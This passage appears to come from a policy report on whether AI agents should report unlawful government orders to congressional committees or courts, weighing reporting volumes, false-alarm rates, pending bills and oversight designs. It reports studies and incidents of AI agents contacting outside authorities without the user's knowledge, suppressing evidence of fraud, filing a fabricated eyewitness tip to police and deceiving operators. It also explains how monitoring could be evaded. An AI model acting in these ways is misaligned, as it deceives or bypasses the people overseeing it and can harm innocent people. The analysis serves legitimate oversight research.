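A committee or judge who could lawfully act on an AI report would still need time to read it. Congress already receives thousands of reports required by federal law each year, according to the Library of Congress (2024), and has no complete list of them. The Clerk of the House publishes a list of reports owed to Congress, but Schuman (2024) told a House appropriations subcommittee that it omits reports owed only to committees, apparently because the Clerk lacked the resources to include them. Notices of covert action go only to committees or a few leaders, so the list would omit them too.

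Many required reports are not urgent. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressionally Mandated Reports* describes some that set out a plan or study a problem, and a committee usually loses little by reading one of them two months late. But a warning that an agency is about to carry out an unlawful order may be useless after two months.

### The people who would read them

The two intelligence committees would be the obvious recipients for reports about secret work. The House committee has 27 members and the Senate committee has 17, and each employs only a few dozen staff. Petersen (2023), in *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023*, counted 9,247 House staff in 2023, less than 5% more than in 1977. Over the same period, staff shifted from committees to members' personal offices. Personal office staff usually can't open an intelligence committee's files.

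The FISC is smaller still, with eleven judges who also hear cases in their own districts. Each week one judge is on duty in Washington and handles most of the court's work with a staff of attorneys and clerks, according to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *July 29, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley* (2013). An attorney first checks whether a proposed application meets the legal requirements. This arrangement suits a court that received 352 applications in 2024, or about seven a week.

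The court's staff also hide the name of the duty judge from the government until the week's proposed applications are in, so that officials can't wait for a judge they prefer. A court that accepted AI reports would need a similar rule, because whoever controls an AI agent could control when it submits a report.

### What happens to millions of bank reports

Mandatory reporting operates at a much larger scale in banking, where the reports described at the start go to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes bureau. Banks and other businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year, about 13,000 a day, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). They also filed 21.5 million currency transaction reports, which they must file when a customer's cash transactions exceed $10,000 in a day.

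Filers of currency reports don't have to decide whether a crime took place, and most of the reports go unread. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's search portal to look at about 5.4% of the reports from 2014 to 2023. Some agencies also download the data into their own systems and may look at other reports there. Agencies opened less than 3% of the reports from those ten years during 2023, even when those systems are included.

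Suspicious activity reports require more judgment, and police may not follow up on most of those either. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed 19 institutions. Those that kept track said law enforcement had contacted them about a median of 4% of their reports. The real rate of use is probably higher, because investigators can use a report without contacting the bank, and the banks wanted to show that the system was wasteful.

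Banks have good reason to send too many reports. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties in the 2025 fiscal year, and a bank risks a penalty if it fails to report a suspicious payment. Reporting an innocent payment takes only some staff time. Congress would create the same incentive if it penalised agencies or AI developers for missed reports but not for false alarms.

Unread reports are still useful because investigators can search them later. The Internal Revenue Service's criminal division found at least one report about the main subject in 88.6% of the cases it opened in 2025, but only 11.7% of its investigations began with a report. Its investigators usually already have a suspect when they search the database for more evidence. The FBI also linked 27.4% of its active public corruption investigations to the reports.

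Of the tax investigations that began with a report, about nine in ten began with a suspicious activity report, though banks file more than four times as many currency reports. A bank employee's judgment evidently identifies cases worth investigating better than a $10,000 threshold does. This is one reason to let an AI agent report what looks unlawful, as long as its judgment is as good as the employee's.

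A committee could store AI reports unread and search them when a need arose, as investigators search FinCEN's database. If a human whistleblower disclosed something like the ICE memo on entering homes, staff could search for every report that mentioned entry without a judge's warrant. This would take few people, but the committee would get no warning from the reports themselves. It would also keep a secret file of accusations against officials, most of whom might have done nothing wrong.

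### What AI agents do when they find wrongdoing

Most of the evidence on how often AI agents would report comes from staged tests. *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* gave agents ordinary work and tools for contacting other people, in settings that contained signs of misconduct. It counted an agent as whistleblowing if the agent told someone outside the conversation, such as a regulator, about suspected misconduct without the user's instruction or knowledge.

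The study found that reporting rates differed widely between model families. Agents reported less often when their assigned task was more complex, and when more tools and a detailed workflow gave them other obvious things to do. A prompt that encouraged them to act morally raised the rate substantially.

An agency could therefore reduce the number of reports without banning them, by giving its AI agents a long checklist or switching to a supplier whose models rarely report. After a month with no reports, a committee would have trouble telling whether officials had obeyed the law or changed the prompt.

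How researchers count reports also matters. The Claude Opus 4 tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) inspired the programmer Theo Browne to build SnitchBench, which compares how readily models contact outside authorities. Another programmer, Simon Willison, published Browne's instructions to the AI system that scores the results. An email to a government address or a news organisation counts, but a message to the company's own compliance office or a warning to the user does not. An agent that went to the company's lawyers would score zero, although many employers would want it to do that.

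Newer tests suggest that agents may also help hide a crime. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), researchers told an AI agent to monitor staff messages at a fictional company. An employee found evidence of fraud and planned to confront the chief executive before going to the federal authorities. The chief executive then harmed the employee and asked the agent to delete the evidence. Most of the 16 models tested suppressed the evidence. The scenario is extreme, and the researchers acknowledge that models sometimes recognise a test, which could change how they act. But the result gives reason to doubt that agents would report most unlawful orders without special training.

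Agents sometimes warn the people they work for. *When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?* (2026) cites a study in which a Claude Sonnet model told its user that it had detected an injection, which is text planted to give the model false instructions. The model sometimes left its task unfinished as a result. In another test, researchers assigned an agent to spy on other agents, and it discovered and reported that the others were coordinating through directory names. An agent that processes visa applications would not be assigned to look for misconduct and might overlook the same clue.

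Agents may also act through people. The failures that Anthropic documented in the summer of 2026 included cases of models coaching human whistleblowers. A committee might receive a report under an employee's name and never learn that an AI agent had suggested it or written most of it.

None of these tests measures how often an agent would accuse someone who had done nothing wrong. That rate matters more than any other number for a committee's workload, and researchers would need to give agents a very large number of ordinary, lawful tasks to measure it.

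On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false accusation through a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model had been assigned to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carry them out, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The submission was a made-up eyewitness account, according to the headline of Sinkewicz's report, *Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account* (2026).

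The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later. They found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) treats the submission of sensitive forms as one of four kinds of unintended behaviour, and says the cases Anthropic has found had minimal real-world effects.

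The model had not found any wrongdoing, so its tip is little evidence of how well an agent would judge an unlawful order. It does show what can happen after a message arrives. The spam label did no harm here because the tip was false, but a true report with the same label would also have sat unread. The delay suggests that Congress should require agencies to track what their AI agents send so they can quickly withdraw mistaken messages.

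### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the government's AI agents carry out 1,000,000 tasks a day, 10 of which involve an unlawful order. The agents catch 9 of those 10 and raise a false alarm on one in every 1,000 lawful tasks.

There are 999,990 lawful tasks, so the agents raise about 1,000 false alarms. The recipient gets about 1,009 reports that day, and only 9 of them, or 0.9%, are right. The general formula is:

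share of reports that are right = (p × c) ÷ (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of tasks that involve an unlawful order (0.00001), c is the share of those orders the agents catch (0.9), and f is the share of lawful tasks that set off a false alarm (0.001). Because p is so small, the result depends mostly on f. If the agents caught all ten unlawful orders, the share of correct reports would rise only to 1%.

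For half the reports to be right, the agents could raise only 9 false alarms across the 999,990 lawful tasks, one for each correct report. Their false alarm rate would have to fall more than a hundredfold, from 1,000 per million to about 9.

If each report took half an hour to read, 1,009 reports would take about 505 hours, or a day's work for 63 people. That is probably more than the whole staff of either intelligence committee. In a single day, the agents would send nearly three times as many reports as the FISC received applications in all of 2024. At 9 false alarms per million, the recipient would get 18 reports a day, which one or two people could read.

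Nobody knows how often officials give AI agents unlawful orders. If the number in the example were 100 a day instead of 10, and the agents caught 90, about 8% of the reports would be right. A larger share of the same AI system's reports would therefore be right under a government that broke the law more often, and a committee could not calculate that share without already knowing how often officials gave unlawful orders.

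### Reducing the number of reports

Congress could try to solve this in several ways. The table applies four of them to the example, again with invented figures. An "unlawful task" is one that involves an unlawful order.

| Remedy | What the example assumes | Reports a day | Right | Unlawful tasks reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | The figures above | 1,009 | 9 (0.9%) | 9 of 10 |
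| Narrower trigger | The trigger covers 10,000 tasks, including 4 of the unlawful ones; the agents catch all 4 and raise 1 false alarm | 5 | 4 (80%) | 4 of 10 |
| Human screening | Staff pass on 8 of the 9 correct reports and 1 in 100 false alarms | 18 | 8 (44%) | 8 of 10 |
| Grouping duplicates | The 9 correct reports come from 3 orders, and the false alarms come from 50 harmless instructions | 53 groups | 3 groups (6%) | 9 of 10 |
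| AI screening | A second AI system passes on 8 of the 9 correct reports and 1 in 50 false alarms | 28 | 8 (29%) | 8 of 10 |

A narrower trigger produces more reliable reports but misses more unlawful orders. It might cover only payments that agencies withhold without telling Congress, or unapproved searches for a senator's messages. Officials who knew the trigger could also avoid it by giving orders it did not cover.

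The number of currency reports that banks file depends heavily on the reporting threshold. The Treasury set the threshold at $10,000 in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. With adjustment, it would have reached about $72,880 by 2023. GAO calculated that an adjusted threshold would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% every year since 2014. Police would have lost the smaller reports that they did read, but they left most reports unopened.

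Narrowing a reporting requirement can also go too far. In 2024, FinCEN began collecting reports on who really owns companies, and in March 2025 it exempted about 99% of the entities that had been required to file. GAO found in a separate review that government agencies' searches of the register stayed generally low through March 2026. The exemption can't be the whole reason, because searches had already dropped sharply in October 2024, and FinCEN also blamed lawsuits and changes to the programme. But investigators have little reason to search a register that leaves out nearly every company.

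With human screening, the trigger stays broad and people discard the weak reports. This works well when few reports arrive. FinCEN's whistleblower programme evaluated 198 new tips, complaints and referrals in the 2025 fiscal year, few enough for a small team to review individually. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) examined human whistleblowers in 15 industries and concluded that programmes work better with enough staff and money.

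In the example, the screeners would have to do the 63 people's reading before the committee saw any reports. They would find about 110 false alarms for every correct report and might start rejecting reports without reading them carefully, so the table's assumption that they would keep 8 of the 9 correct reports may be optimistic. It would also matter where Congress put the screeners, because an office inside the agency could discard reports that embarrassed the agency.

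Grouping duplicate reports works better for unlawful policies than for single orders. The ICE memo was one document, but an AI agent that processed arrests might have reported it hundreds of times. A committee needs to read about the memo once and know how many arrests relied on it. False alarms should form groups too, because an agent that misunderstands a lawful rule will probably make the same mistake whenever it applies the rule. If each group took half an hour to screen, grouping reports before people read them would reduce the staff needed in the example from 63 to three or four.

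A group can hide differences between its members, though. Some residents may have let the officers in while others did not, and the legality of an entry could depend on that. Bank reports have a similar problem. Some law enforcement agencies told GAO that large currency reports were not useful when they combined the transactions of unrelated people.

AI tools could do much of the grouping and first reading of reports for legislative and court staff. Anthropic has already used such tools to search more of its own records than people could read. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the search, which looked for cases where models had reached the open internet during tests. All four came from evaluations that the same outside partner had built, so they would have fit in one group.

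In that search, even a tool with a false alarm rate of one in a million would have flagged about 481 harmless transcripts along with the four real cases. Anthropic's staff could have checked that many, and they had full access to the company's records. But a committee that got 481 false alarms about secret programmes would have to ask the agencies for the facts each time.

A second AI system helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. If both use the same model and that model misreads a statute, the second system will tend to approve the first one's false alarms. Congress would do better to use a model from another developer and test it on reports whose correct answers are already known.

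AI tools can also introduce errors. In 2025 two federal judges withdrew rulings that contained serious mistakes, and later told Senator Chuck Grassley that members of their staff had used AI to help draft them. AI models have improved a great deal since then, but a committee member who read only an AI summary of a report would still be relying on one AI system to evaluate another's work. Any official accused in the report would want a person to have checked the evidence.

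### Reading a report and acting on it

More staff and better software would not make a committee act. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence* (2018) says that Congress took little interest in overseeing the intelligence agencies before it created the intelligence committees in 1976 and 1977. Subcommittees of the armed services committees were nominally responsible for the CIA. Leverett Saltonstall, a Republican senator with access to CIA briefings, told the Senate in 1956 that the agency was willing to talk but that he would rather not know some things.

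Legislators sometimes neglect secret material even when it is short and important. Before Congress voted on war with Iraq in October 2002, every senator could read a 92-page intelligence estimate of Iraq's weapons in a secure room. The *Washington Post* later reported that no more than six had read beyond the five-page summary. The senators had time to read it all, but many had probably made up their minds, and the full document contained doubts that would have made a vote for war harder to defend.

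The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz argued in 1984 that Congress prefers "fire alarms" to "police patrols". Members would rather wait for voters and interest groups to complain than search for violations themselves, because this takes less time and they get credit for helping. AI reports would also save Congress from having to search for violations. But an AI agent does not vote, and a member who acts on a secret report often can't tell voters about it, so the member would get much less credit.

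Party control affects which reports a committee ignores and which it pursues. A majority from the president's party has a reason to leave reports unread, and it can point to the 99% that are wrong. A majority from the other party has a reason to look for the most embarrassing reports, and if 1,000 false alarms arrive every day, some will look terrible. An official could then face a subpoena over a lawful order. Reducing false alarms would save time and give both parties fewer excuses to ignore reports or pursue baseless ones.

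Judges have less freedom than legislators to ignore a matter that is properly before them. The FISC has to rule on the government's applications even when the answer is inconvenient, so its main limits are its jurisdiction and its small staff.

Congress could try to make its committees less partisan. CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, proposed reducing the majority on the House Intelligence Committee to one seat and giving the senior minority member the title of vice chairman. The House could do both by changing its rules, without passing a law. The committee has not adopted the smaller majority and currently has 15 Republicans and 12 Democrats.

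The Senate Intelligence Committee already has a one-seat majority and a vice chairman. These arrangements did not help Senator Wyden in 2026 when, by his account, the majority refused to let him discuss the secret activities that troubled him. Members could ignore an AI agent's report more easily than they could ignore a colleague on their own committee.

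## Proposals for AI notices, tested on one case

Officials, rather than AI agents, could send notices about AI. They would send far fewer than agents might, because each notice would concern a deployment or a malfunction rather than a single suspicious instruction. The most developed proposals take this approach and borrow from the covert action and war powers laws. In other designs, software would do some of the reporting work, from drafting an official's notice to writing to a committee itself.

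### A signed determination for high-risk AI

Deeks (2023), in *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?*, proposed that the president should have to sign an "AI Determination" before any agency used a high-risk national security AI tool. The document would briefly describe the tool and name the agencies allowed to use it. The president would have to determine that the tool was necessary to promote national security, that using it would not break the law, and that the benefits outweighed the risks. The president would then have to notify certain committees within a short period, whose length Deeks does not specify, and keep them informed about significant failures and changes.

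A tool would count as high-risk if it posed a significant risk of loss of life, or if its unauthorised disclosure could foreseeably do serious damage to US diplomatic or military relations. Deeks's examples include systems that could start an armed conflict or use force on their own, and tools that lead directly to decisions to detain or prosecute people. The detention and prosecution tools fit neither test very well, so Congress would have to name them separately.

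Besides informing Congress, signing a determination would make it hard for the president to claim later not to have known about the tool. Deeks also expects the work of drafting the determination to produce a group of lawyers from several agencies, like the one that has reviewed covert action findings. If Congress thought requiring the president's signature was too slow, it could accept a cabinet member's. That would give up some accountability, but it may be the only practical option for a military that deploys dozens of such tools a year.

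Deeks would also adapt the ban on covert action aimed at US politics. Her version would cover uses of AI with "a high likelihood" of influencing American politics or opinion, even if nobody intended it, and so would limit the government's use of deepfakes. But the wording she suggests applies only to "high risk AI". A program that writes persuasive articles for American voters endangers no one's life, and exposing it might not damage relations with any foreign country, so the determination and the ban might not apply to it. Congress could fix this by adding domestic political influence to the definition of "high risk AI".

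Deeks extended the proposal in a 2025 book, *The Double Black Box*. According to Patel's *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* (2025), the book adds proposals for a notice modelled on the War Powers Resolution for certain AI decisions, a ban on AI in nuclear command and control, and a joint committee of Congress on AI. In a preview for Just Security, also titled *The Double Black Box*, Deeks describes this committee as an in-house think tank with a permanent staff. Deeks also proposes there that Congress at least require reports on national security AI if it cannot agree on a full statute.

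Patel, who works on national security at the Brennan Center, thinks such reports would be an improvement but doubts that the older laws transfer easily. A covert operation or troop deployment is a separate event with a beginning, but an AI system that helps commanders in battle may run continuously, so somebody has to decide which of its outputs warrant a notice. Patel also asks whether members and their staff could evaluate the information if they got it. Deeks's proposed duty to report significant changes partly answers the first point, since a new model or a new kind of target is an event. It would do little to help members and staff evaluate the information, which is presumably why Deeks wants the joint committee.

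### The notices in S. 4656

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a more detailed bill on June 2, 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), S. 4656, applies only to the Defense Department. It would require a written decision by an official at least as senior as an under secretary, or by the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, before the department deployed AI for a "high-consequence" use. That official would first have to ensure that the department had tested the system, reviewed its legality and set up logs good enough for an investigation.

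High-consequence uses include help with lethal targeting, autonomous weapons, cyber operations that affect outside networks, and certain kinds of analysis of people in the United States. Under the bill, the Secretary of Defense would notify both Armed Services committees at least 15 days before first deploying any category of such use. In extraordinary circumstances affecting national security, the secretary could instead give notice, with reasons, up to 48 hours after deployment. The bill has no Gang of Eight option. The notice would have to identify the people accountable for the system's decisions. The committees could ask questions or threaten the department's funding but could not veto the deployment.

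The word "category" weakens this duty. Once the department had told Congress that it was using AI to support lethal targeting, it could replace the model or use it in a new war without notifying Congress again. An annual briefing might reveal the change, perhaps months later.

S. 4656 also covers incidents, as does the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). That bill, H.R. 9477 from Representative Nathaniel Moran, concerns AI developers in general. Both bills cover the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

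| Bill | Event | Who tells whom | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S. 4656 | First deployment of a high-consequence category | Secretary of Defense to both Armed Services committees | 15 days before, or 48 hours after in extraordinary circumstances |
| S. 4656 | Theft of weights, foreign infiltration, a compromised supplier, or tampering with data or instructions | Contractor to the department | 72 hours after discovery |
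| S. 4656 | A serious vulnerability, or worrying model behaviour that the department did not know about | Contractor to the department | 7 days after discovery |
| S. 4656 | Any of these incidents | Secretary of Defense to both Armed Services committees | 7 days after the contractor's report or the department's own discovery |
| H.R. 9477 | A model tries to evade oversight, somebody steals weights, a model shows dangerous capabilities, or only luck prevents serious harm | Developer to the Secretary of Commerce | 7 days after the developer knows or reasonably believes it happened |
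| H.R. 9477 | A developer's report shows an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm | Secretary of Commerce to ten congressional leaders and committee chairs | 48 hours after receiving the report |

If a military contractor found that its model had deceived its operators, the committees might learn of it two weeks later under S. 4656. The deception could go undetected for much longer than that. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, notes that Anthropic did not detect its model's July tip to the Philadelphia police until late September. A deadline that starts at discovery would have affected only the last week or two of that delay.

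H.R. 9477 would let the Commerce Department fine a developer up to $2 million for each day of a violation. It would also stop plaintiffs and prosecutors from using a developer's report as evidence against that developer, which should make the reports more candid. Ten people in Congress would hear about an urgent incident, but only two of them, the minority party's leaders, would be from that party, so the group would be less balanced than the Gang of Eight.

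Neither bill requires notice of an unlawful order. Both mostly cover what a model does, or what thieves and foreign agents do to it, so an official's illegal instruction to a model that works perfectly does not count as an incident. The voluntary guidance that three federal agencies published in October 2026 has the same limit. According to Hoefer, it defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant "uninstructed actions" that compromise its operator's controls.

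An agent that reported such an order might cause a reportable incident. S. 4656 lists "unauthorized autonomous action" among the behaviours that contractors must report. If a military AI agent wrote to a senator without permission, its developer might have to tell the Pentagon within a week, and the Pentagon would have to tell Congress. Any law that allowed AI reports would need to exempt them from this requirement.

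### Where the bills stand

Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. The Senate referred S. 4656 to its Armed Services Committee on the day Gillibrand introduced it. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists no action on H.R. 9477 after its referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on June 25. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that House committees had approved 11 other AI bills by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor. One of the 11 would require incident reports and outside audits from developers.

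Senators have kept introducing new proposals. AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026) describes a July bill that had no cosponsors and aimed to improve the tracking of AI security and safety incidents. Vincent (2026) reported in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that a bipartisan group proposed reporting requirements in October for the Pentagon's large AI contractors.

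Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year, so that act offers a better chance. Section 1061 of the 2026 act, which is already law, gives Congress more oversight of autonomous weapons and lets it see the Pentagon's legal analysis, according to Lawfare. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the 2027 act on June 10. Liang (2026) explains in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the AI provisions largely follow a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons instead of Gillibrand's. They would require records of the data and logic that weapons use to select targets, and a repository for failures and near misses. They are less specific about domestic surveillance than other Democratic proposals. The House version has less detail and leaves more to the Pentagon.

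The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on July 22. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, reported that Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate version the week before because of the Iran war. As of mid-October, only the committee had approved the Senate text, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. The two chambers were still negotiating in mid-November. If the final act keeps the Senate's AI provisions, it will require better records of how weapons choose targets. Those records would help an investigator, but keeping them would not by itself notify a committee of an unlawful order.

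### A campaign aimed at voters

An invented case shows how these notices would work, along with five designs that give software a larger role. Suppose an intelligence agency has an AI agent that writes and places articles abroad for approved covert operations. Four weeks before a congressional election, an official tells the agent to set up 200 false local news accounts and persuade voters in three states that the president's opponents plan to cut their pensions. The agency's task form has a field for the finding that authorises each operation. The official leaves it blank because there is no finding, and none could lawfully authorise this operation.

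Suppose the agency also holds exercises in which the agent plays a hostile government, so analysts can practise spotting propaganda. The instruction is the same and the finding field is blank again, but the accounts exist only on a closed network. A good design would trigger a report for the real campaign but not for the exercise.

An official notice would almost certainly fail here. If Deeks's statute covered a propaganda tool at all, it would require the president to sign a document stating that the campaign was lawful. An official who wanted to keep the campaign quiet would not prepare the document. S. 4656 would not apply to the CIA. If a defence agency ran the campaign and the agent built profiles of individual voters, that use would fall into one of the bill's high-consequence categories, and the department might owe the Armed Services committees 15 days' notice. The bill would also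 prohibit much of that profiling, and officials who ignored the prohibition would be very unlikely to report it.

Officials can block this notice simply by not sending it. A mistaken notice about the exercise would waste a little of the committees' time. It would be a more serious error if members treated the notices they receive as a complete list of what the agency does with AI.

Automatic drafting and timing, the first of the five designs, would help a little more. Software would watch for events that require a notice, fill in the dates, amounts and agencies, and count the days until the deadline. A person would still check and sign the draft. The software would have helped with the State Department's late reports on international agreements.

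In the case, a program that only tracked signed findings would have nothing to report. Congress could instead require the program to send a draft notice to the agency's general counsel and the official who owes the notice whenever spending on a media operation has no finding attached. The general counsel could stop the campaign that day, but the official could delete the draft or prevent it by entering the task as "audience research". The exercise would trigger the same draft, and somebody would dismiss it in a minute. If a hurried official signed a wrong draft, though, the committees would receive a false signed statement.

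Even if a draft were deleted, the official who received it could not later say that nobody had noticed the missing finding, if someone outside the agency could see that the draft had existed.

### A record that a committee can search

The second design would therefore keep a protected record of what people told the agent to do. Each entry would list the instruction, who gave it, any approvals and what the agent did. The agent would not accuse anyone. A committee would ask to see the entries because it suspected something or as part of a routine inspection.

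The October guidance already recommends tamper-resistant logs. One common method gives every entry a fingerprint, a short code that software computes from the entry together with the fingerprint before it:

fingerprint of entry n = H(entry n, fingerprint of entry n − 1)

H is a public function whose output, the fingerprint, changes completely if anyone alters a single letter of the input. An official who edited entry 500 would change its fingerprint and all the later ones. If the agency sent its newest fingerprint to the committee every night, the committee could later check whether anyone had rewritten the log. The fingerprints would reveal nothing about the secrets in the entries, but they also could not reveal an instruction that nobody had logged.

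Some European overseers already inspect intelligence agencies' records directly. Norway's parliament elects the EOS Committee, which searches the services' computer systems itself during inspections. In December 2019 the committee reported to parliament that the Police Security Service had unlawfully collected and stored large amounts of data about air passengers.

In the Netherlands, the review committee for the intelligence services (CTIVD) also has direct access to their systems. Through that access it found problems with how the services kept bulk datasets, which mostly concern people who are not under investigation, and it criticised the practice in 2020. Its review reports are not binding, so ministers could let the services keep the data, and they did. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom then complained to the committee's complaints division, which can issue binding decisions.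 In June 2022 the division used that power to order the services to destroy five datasets.

Denmark's experience is less encouraging. The Danish Intelligence Oversight Board may enter any premises where staff can open the intelligence services' records. In August 2020 it accused the foreign intelligence service of withholding important information and giving the board false answers. Years of access had apparently not been enough, because the board relied on documents that one or more whistleblowers had given it the previous year. In December 2021 a commission of inquiry found no grounds for criticising the service. Inspectors still need to know where to look even when they can open every file, and the files may not make the agency's defence obvious.

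US committees usually ask an agency for documents and wait. To copy the European practice, Congress would have to give cleared staff members accounts on the agency's network or send them to read the log on its premises. A more limited arrangement would use the separate auditing system that O'Keefe and colleagues suggest. Committee staff could submit questions to it and get back only counts. In the test case, they could ask how many tasks used media tools on American audiences without a finding.

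The answer might be 12, of which 11 were exercises. Staff would then have grounds to demand the entry that was not an exercise. The committee could hold a secret hearing, refuse to replenish the agency's reserve fund or refer the matter to prosecutors. It would probably act too late for the election, because nothing in this design prompts anyone to look during those four weeks.

An agency could block the design by refusing access or by running the campaign on a system without a log. The second would be hard to hide if Congress required every agent to have a log and the agency had to account for its computers. An error would do less damage than under most other designs, since a person would read the exercise entry in context before accusing anyone. But a complete record of secret instructions would be extremely valuable to a foreign spy, and a breach could expose lawful operations as well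 as unlawful ones.

### A cleared office or a direct message

Under the third design, the agent would send a warning to an office of cleared human staff, who would decide whether to forward it. Congress could have the agent send a warning whenever the finding field is blank for a task that involves a covert audience in the United States. It could also let the agent use its own judgment about other orders, though this would cause more false alarms.

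The office would have a week or two to check whether the accounts were live, ask for the missing finding and hear the agency's explanation. If the campaign was an exercise, a phone call would reveal that. If it was real, the office could alert the general counsel immediately and then report to the intelligence committees.

The location of this office would matter a great deal. An inspector general's staff already have clearances and know the agency, and one of them could adopt the agent's warning and file it as an urgent concern. If everyone used all the time the law allows, the complaint would reach the committees after 21 days, one week before the election. The director could still hold it back, as happened in 2019, and the president could dismiss the inspector general. An office inside Congress would be harder to intimidate, but the agency would be more reluctant to give it access.

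Patel suggests a compromise for human staff that would also suit this office. Congress could give the agencies' internal AI overseers direct reporting lines to the committees. The office would stay inside the agency but could forward warnings without the director's permission. Congress could also require a weekly count of the warnings received, so that an office that kept forwarding none of them would have to explain why.

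Agencies could most easily defeat this design by changing the agent's instructions so that it never sent a warning. A mistake by the agent would take up some of the office's time and might put an innocent official under suspicion for a few days, but the official's reputation would probably survive because the inquiry would stay secret.

The fourth design removes the office and has the agent send its message straight to the intelligence committees through a secure connection, using the same trigger. The message could arrive before the first false article appeared, almost four weeks before the election, which would give the committees more time than any of the other designs.

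The committees might not use the message well. Their chairs would call the agency's director, who might answer that the agent had misread an exercise. Without the protected record, staff could not easily tell whether this was true. A majority from the president's party might accept the answer, and the minority could not discuss the message in public. Even so, a director who knew that 44 legislators had received the message might well cancel the campaign.

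An agency could block the message by cutting the connection, or make the committees ignore it by letting hundreds of trivial warnings through. Someone could also misuse the channel. A spy who could type instructions to the agent might describe an imaginary crime and ask for a secret file, hoping the agent would attach the file to its message. An employee with a grudge could enter an illegal order under a colleague's name.

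A fixed form would limit this damage. The message could contain only the date, the system's identifying number and a code for the trigger, such as "US audience, no finding". The committees would get less information and have to ask for the details, but there would be little to leak. The message would still amount to an unchecked accusation, and in an election month some members would be tempted to hint at what they had received.

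### Advice to a court

In the fifth design, an AI system would answer technical questions from a judge. It would do so only in a case that already exists, so this design would do nothing about the campaign during its first days. Voters would not know that the government was behind the articles. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that a government agent can act online without showing that it belongs to the government, which makes it hard to know whom to sue.

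Suppose a local newspaper noticed that one of the false accounts was using its name and sued whoever was responsible. The newspaper would have an injury of its own. An AI system chosen by the judge could compare the 200 accounts, estimate whether one program had written for all of them, and explain how certain that estimate was. If the judge obtained part of the agency's log, the system could check the fingerprints. The judge could then order the agency to stop, though the election might be over by then.

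The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court would have a role only if the agency had used surveillance data, perhaps to choose which voters to target. Deeks expects the court to ask about an AI system's training data and error rates when the government relies on the system in a wiretap application. Patel is less sure the court would ask, and suggests that Congress could require the disclosure. Patel also thinks that, if Congress restores Section 702, the court could review the use of AI in surveillance under that section when it approves the programme's rules.

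The agency could undermine this design by claiming the state secrets privilege over the log. A mistake could also lead a judge to hold the agency responsible for accounts that a foreign government had created. A human expert would have to answer for the system's conclusions in court. Nobody would raise the exercise, since nobody outside the agency would have seen it.

### The results compared

| Design | What starts it | First recipient, and what they can do | How the agency could block it | Harm from an error | Likely result in the case |
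| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Official notice | First use of a listed kind of AI, or a signed determination | Committees; question officials, cut funding | Send nothing | Members assume the list is complete | No report |
| Automatic drafting | Spending with no finding attached | General counsel and the responsible official; stop the campaign or sign the notice | Mislabel the task, delete the draft | A hurried official signs a false notice | Possible early stop, but only if someone inside objects |
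| Protected record | A committee's request | Committee staff; demand entries, hold hearings | Refuse access, use a system without a log | A breach exposes lawful secrets | Good evidence, probably after the election |
| Cleared office | A blank finding field and a US audience | Cleared investigators; check the facts, warn lawyers, tell the committees | Rewrite the agent's instructions, delay forwarding | A few days of secret suspicion | A checked report about a week before the election |
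| Direct message | The same as for the office | Committees; question the director, threaten funding | Cut the connection, flood it with trivial warnings | An unchecked accusation during a campaign | An immediate warning that is hard to verify |
| Advice to a court | A judge's question in an existing case | The judge; order the agency to stop | Claim the state secrets privilege | The judge blames the wrong government | Useful only if someone sues, and probably late |

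The cleared office and the protected record work best together. The office can check a warning against the record and act on it before the election. If the office reports nothing, the committees can search the record for warnings it never forwarded. A direct message is faster, but the committees would need the same record to use it.

This ranking depends on the case. If the campaign started in an hour, only the automatic draft and the direct message could arrive in time. If the order were ambiguous, say a campaign aimed at Canadian voters that many Americans would also read, a human office would be much more useful, because a blank field would no longer be enough to decide the question.

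### Three objections

#### Presidential control

The president's lawyers would object to any design that lets a subordinate, human or not, decide what Congress learns. The objection is strongest against the direct message and weaker against an automatic draft, which an official still signs, or a log that a committee has to request.

The best reply is that several of these designs would strengthen a president's control over the agencies. Deeks's determination would bring each high-risk tool to the president before anyone used it. In the case, the official might be acting without the president's knowledge, as Reagan said his staff had done when they diverted money to the Contras. The president would want the warning too, and Congress could provide for the White House counsel to receive a copy. The reply does not help when the president gave the order, but a president has no lawful authority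 to run this campaign, so the report would not take away any control the president was entitled to. When an order's legality is genuinely in dispute, the president's lawyers would have a better argument for reviewing a report before it is sent.

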